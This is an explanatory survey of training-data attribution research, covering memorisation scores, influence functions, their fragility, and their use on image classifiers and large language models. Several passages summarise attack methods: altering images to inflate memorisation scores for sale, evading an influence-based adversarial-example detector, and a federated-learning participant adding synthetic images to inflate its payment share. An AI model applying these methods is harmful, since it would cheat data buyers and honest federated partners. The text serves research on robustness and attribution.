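Boundary distance and k both grow with the score gap, so one would expect them to be correlated. But boundary distance also depends on how sensitive the gap is to the input, while k depends on how sensitive it is to the training data. In logistic regression, only the sensitivity to the training data varies between inputs, because a small change in the weights has more effect on an input with large feature values, or on one in a direction that few training examples cover. This may be why Yang and colleagues found many confident predictions with a small k.

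The regression's boundary between "low" and "high" is at x = 1.67, and removing C moves it to 2.5. This changes the label of every input between those two points, including one at 2.4 that was well inside the "high" region. An input at 1.6 keeps its label, even though it is very close to the original boundary.

In deep networks, a short boundary distance doesn't imply a small k. Paiton and colleagues found that an ordinary network's boundary was very close to almost all of their CIFAR-10 images, whereas *Datamodels* puts k above 250 for about half of the images it tested. One reason may be that the two measurements concern different boundaries. An attack finds the nearest weak spot of one trained network, which may disappear after retraining. The estimates of k average over many retrained networks, so such weak spots mostly cancel out. It is still unclear whether images with a small k tend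 to be closer to the boundary than other images. Finding out would require measuring k and boundary distance on the same images and networks.

### Memorisation scores

An example can also influence its own prediction. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the memorisation of a training example as the probability that a network labels it correctly when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. Both probabilities are over the randomness of training. If networks label a picture correctly 95% of the time when trained with it and 20% of the time when trained without it, its memorisation score is 0.75. Removing such a picture from the training set is usually enough to flip the network's prediction for it.

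Measuring this directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet, and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, on random selections of 70% of the data. For every image, they compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't. They used the same networks to estimate the influence of each training image on each test image.

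On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Some were outliers or had the wrong label, and others were unusual but valid members of their class. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. Memorised images are therefore useful on the whole. Feldman's explanation is that a class contains many rare subtypes, and when a subtype has only one training image, a network must memorise that image to recognise the subtype.

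Feldman and Zhang found that some ImageNet test images depend strongly on a single training image. They identified 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct label on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs included 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set), of which 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike.

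They also tried a method that needs less compute, training only the last layer on each subset and keeping the rest of the network fixed. It failed to detect memorised examples, and its influence estimates were much worse. This matters for the clownfish experiment and others that take the same shortcut, since most memorisation seems to happen in the earlier layers.

### Raising a memorisation score on purpose

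Some online markets sell training data, and a high memorisation score could justify a high price. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Tue Do, Varun Chandrasekaran and Daniel Alabi tested whether a seller could raise the score by altering images while keeping their labels. They tried four alterations:

- They replaced the image with one from another dataset.
- They treated the image as a matrix and replaced it with its pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that always exists.
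- They searched for an image whose pixel values were as different as possible from the original's.
- They moved the image just across the decision boundary with DeepFool.

True memorisation scores take a lot of computation, so most of the tests used three substitutes that take less. One substitute measures how slowly a network becomes confident of an image's label during training. The table gives its results on ResNet-18 when the seller altered ten images. The first row is the average score of unaltered images, and the other rows show how much each alteration added.

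| Alteration | MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average score) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Another dataset | +0.51 | +0.48 | +0.58 |
| Pseudoinverse | +0.67 | +0.79 | +0.64 |
| Distant pixel values | +0.33 | +0.59 | +0.39 |
| DeepFool | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.03 |

The pseudoinverse also raised the true memorisation score, which the researchers estimated from 100 networks per run. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-11 network, unaltered images averaged 0.23, and ten pseudoinverse images scored 0.43 higher. With 1,000 altered images, the gain fell to 0.09. The alterations changed CIFAR-10 test accuracy by no more than about 2.3 percentage points, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would be unlikely to notice them. Looking at the images might reveal them, because a pseudoinverse has little visible meaning, but the researchers reply that nobody can inspect a large dataset by hand.

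A network can't infer that a strange pattern has the label "dog", so it has to memorise the pattern, and the score correctly reflects this. But memorisation doesn't measure an image's value, because only some memorised images help the network classify new ones.

DeepFool's failure is more relevant to robustness. Moving images to the boundary barely changed their scores, and starting from images that the network was already unsure about helped only slightly. Networks might be expected to memorise images near the boundary, since small changes in training could put them on either side. The scores probably changed little because DeepFool hardly changes the image. It finds a small change that alters one network's prediction, but the score comes from another network that trains on the altered image with its original label. For that second network, a slightly altered picture of a dog is still an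 ordinary example of a dog. The experiment therefore doesn't show that boundary distance and memorisation are unrelated for natural images. It also tested DeepFool only on the substitute scores.

### Comparing influential examples with neighbours

If influential and similar examples normally overlap, a mismatch between them could be a warning sign. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, built a detector of adversarial examples on this idea. For a given image, it works as follows:

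1. Use the influence function to find the training images that most helped the network's prediction and those that most hurt it.
2. Rank all the training images by their distance from the input in the network's representation.
3. Record the rank and distance of each of the influential images.
4. Give these numbers to a logistic regression that has learned to separate ordinary images from adversarial ones.

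In one CIFAR-10 example, the 25 most helpful training images for an ordinary picture lay close to its 25 nearest neighbours. For an adversarial copy of the picture, the two groups were far apart. This detector checks whether a picture's nearest neighbours are the training images that support the prediction. It does not use the neighbours' labels, whereas Deep k-Nearest Neighbors looks for disagreement among them.

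Cohen and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a house-number dataset for six attacks, including DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The detector is slow because every new image requires an influence score for each training image. It also must be trained on adversarial examples, so its results may not carry over to kinds of attack missing from its training data.

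The six standard attacks are designed to change the label, not to fool a detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to move the image's representation towards the training images that support the wrong label. Sitawarin and Wagner defeated Deep k-Nearest Neighbors in a similar way. Matching influential images as well as neighbours is probably harder, but high detection rates against the standard attacks don't show how much harder.

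### Influence estimates in deep networks

The influence function is derived by assuming that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. A deep network's loss has many valleys, and training often stops before reaching the bottom of one. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with the results of retraining on datasets ranging from Iris, a small table of flower measurements, to ImageNet. The estimates were fairly accurate for small networks such as LeNet but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy also depended on weight decay, the method of approximating the Hessian and the choice of test image.

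Yadav and Chaudhuri found little effect when they removed the training examples that influence functions ranked highest. Between 19% and 23% of CIFAR-10 predictions changed, whether they removed one example or twenty. Removing nearest neighbours gave similar results. But to save time they searched only a random sample of 1,000 training images for influential examples, so they would usually have missed the most influential ones in the full set.

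Retraining is an unreliable way to check influence estimates, because a new random starting point may change a prediction more than removing one image does. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the earlier experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and suggest that the checking procedures may have caused some of the apparent fragility. The linear formulas of *Datamodels* avoid much of the problem with random starting points because they predict an average over many networks. When researchers removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, the predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96.

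In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions measure something different from the effect of retraining. Retraining from scratch may reach a different minimum of the loss and produce a quite different network, whereas an influence function describes changes near the current one. The paper shows that it approximates the result of starting from the trained network and raising its loss on the chosen example, while penalising changes to its weights and to its outputs on the training data.

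This defence works for some purposes. The estimates can help someone find mislabelled training images, because a wrong label stands out either way. But a student contesting a grade wants to know what the model would have decided if it had never been trained on a certain essay. For a deep network, only repeated retraining, or a method checked against retraining, can answer that.

Influence estimates can also change with the test image, which affects the formula only through the gradient of the test loss. Ghorbani and colleagues show for a simple network that a small perturbation can cause a larger relative change in this gradient as the number of input values grows. Many tiny changes add up, much as in Goodfellow's explanation of adversarial examples. This helps explain why Ghorbani's attacks on influence rankings worked.

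### Attribution in large models and shared training

Researchers now usually call this field training-data attribution. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using a simplified form of the Hessian. In larger models, the most influential training texts tended to share a theme with the model's output, not just particular words. Retraining a model of that size once for every text is impractical, so Grosse and colleagues checked their approximation on smaller networks, against the kind of change that Bae and colleagues describe as the standard of accuracy.

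Attribution also increasingly involves money. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospitals that train a shared model and divide payments by contribution. They use federated learning, which lets them train the model without pooling their records. In each round, every participant trains the current model on its own data and sends the changed weights to a server, which combines them. The server can score a participant by how much its update improves the model's accuracy, averaged over the different orders in which the updates might arrive.

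Gao and colleagues show that one dishonest participant can inflate its score by adding a few synthetic images to its own data, made with a ready-made image generator and labelled with classes that its real data lack. The participant adjusts the images until the weight changes they cause are similar in size to the shared model's recent progress and point in the same direction, while the images still teach the model the intended label. The attacker needs neither the other participants' data nor access to the server's scoring.

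The attack consistently raised the dishonest participant's score across several datasets, models and scoring methods. It didn't reduce accuracy or trigger defences that check for unusual updates. Covering missing classes may be a small but real contribution. However, the attack is designed to leave the final model's accuracy almost unchanged, so when the participants divide a fixed payment, the attacker's extra share comes from the others.
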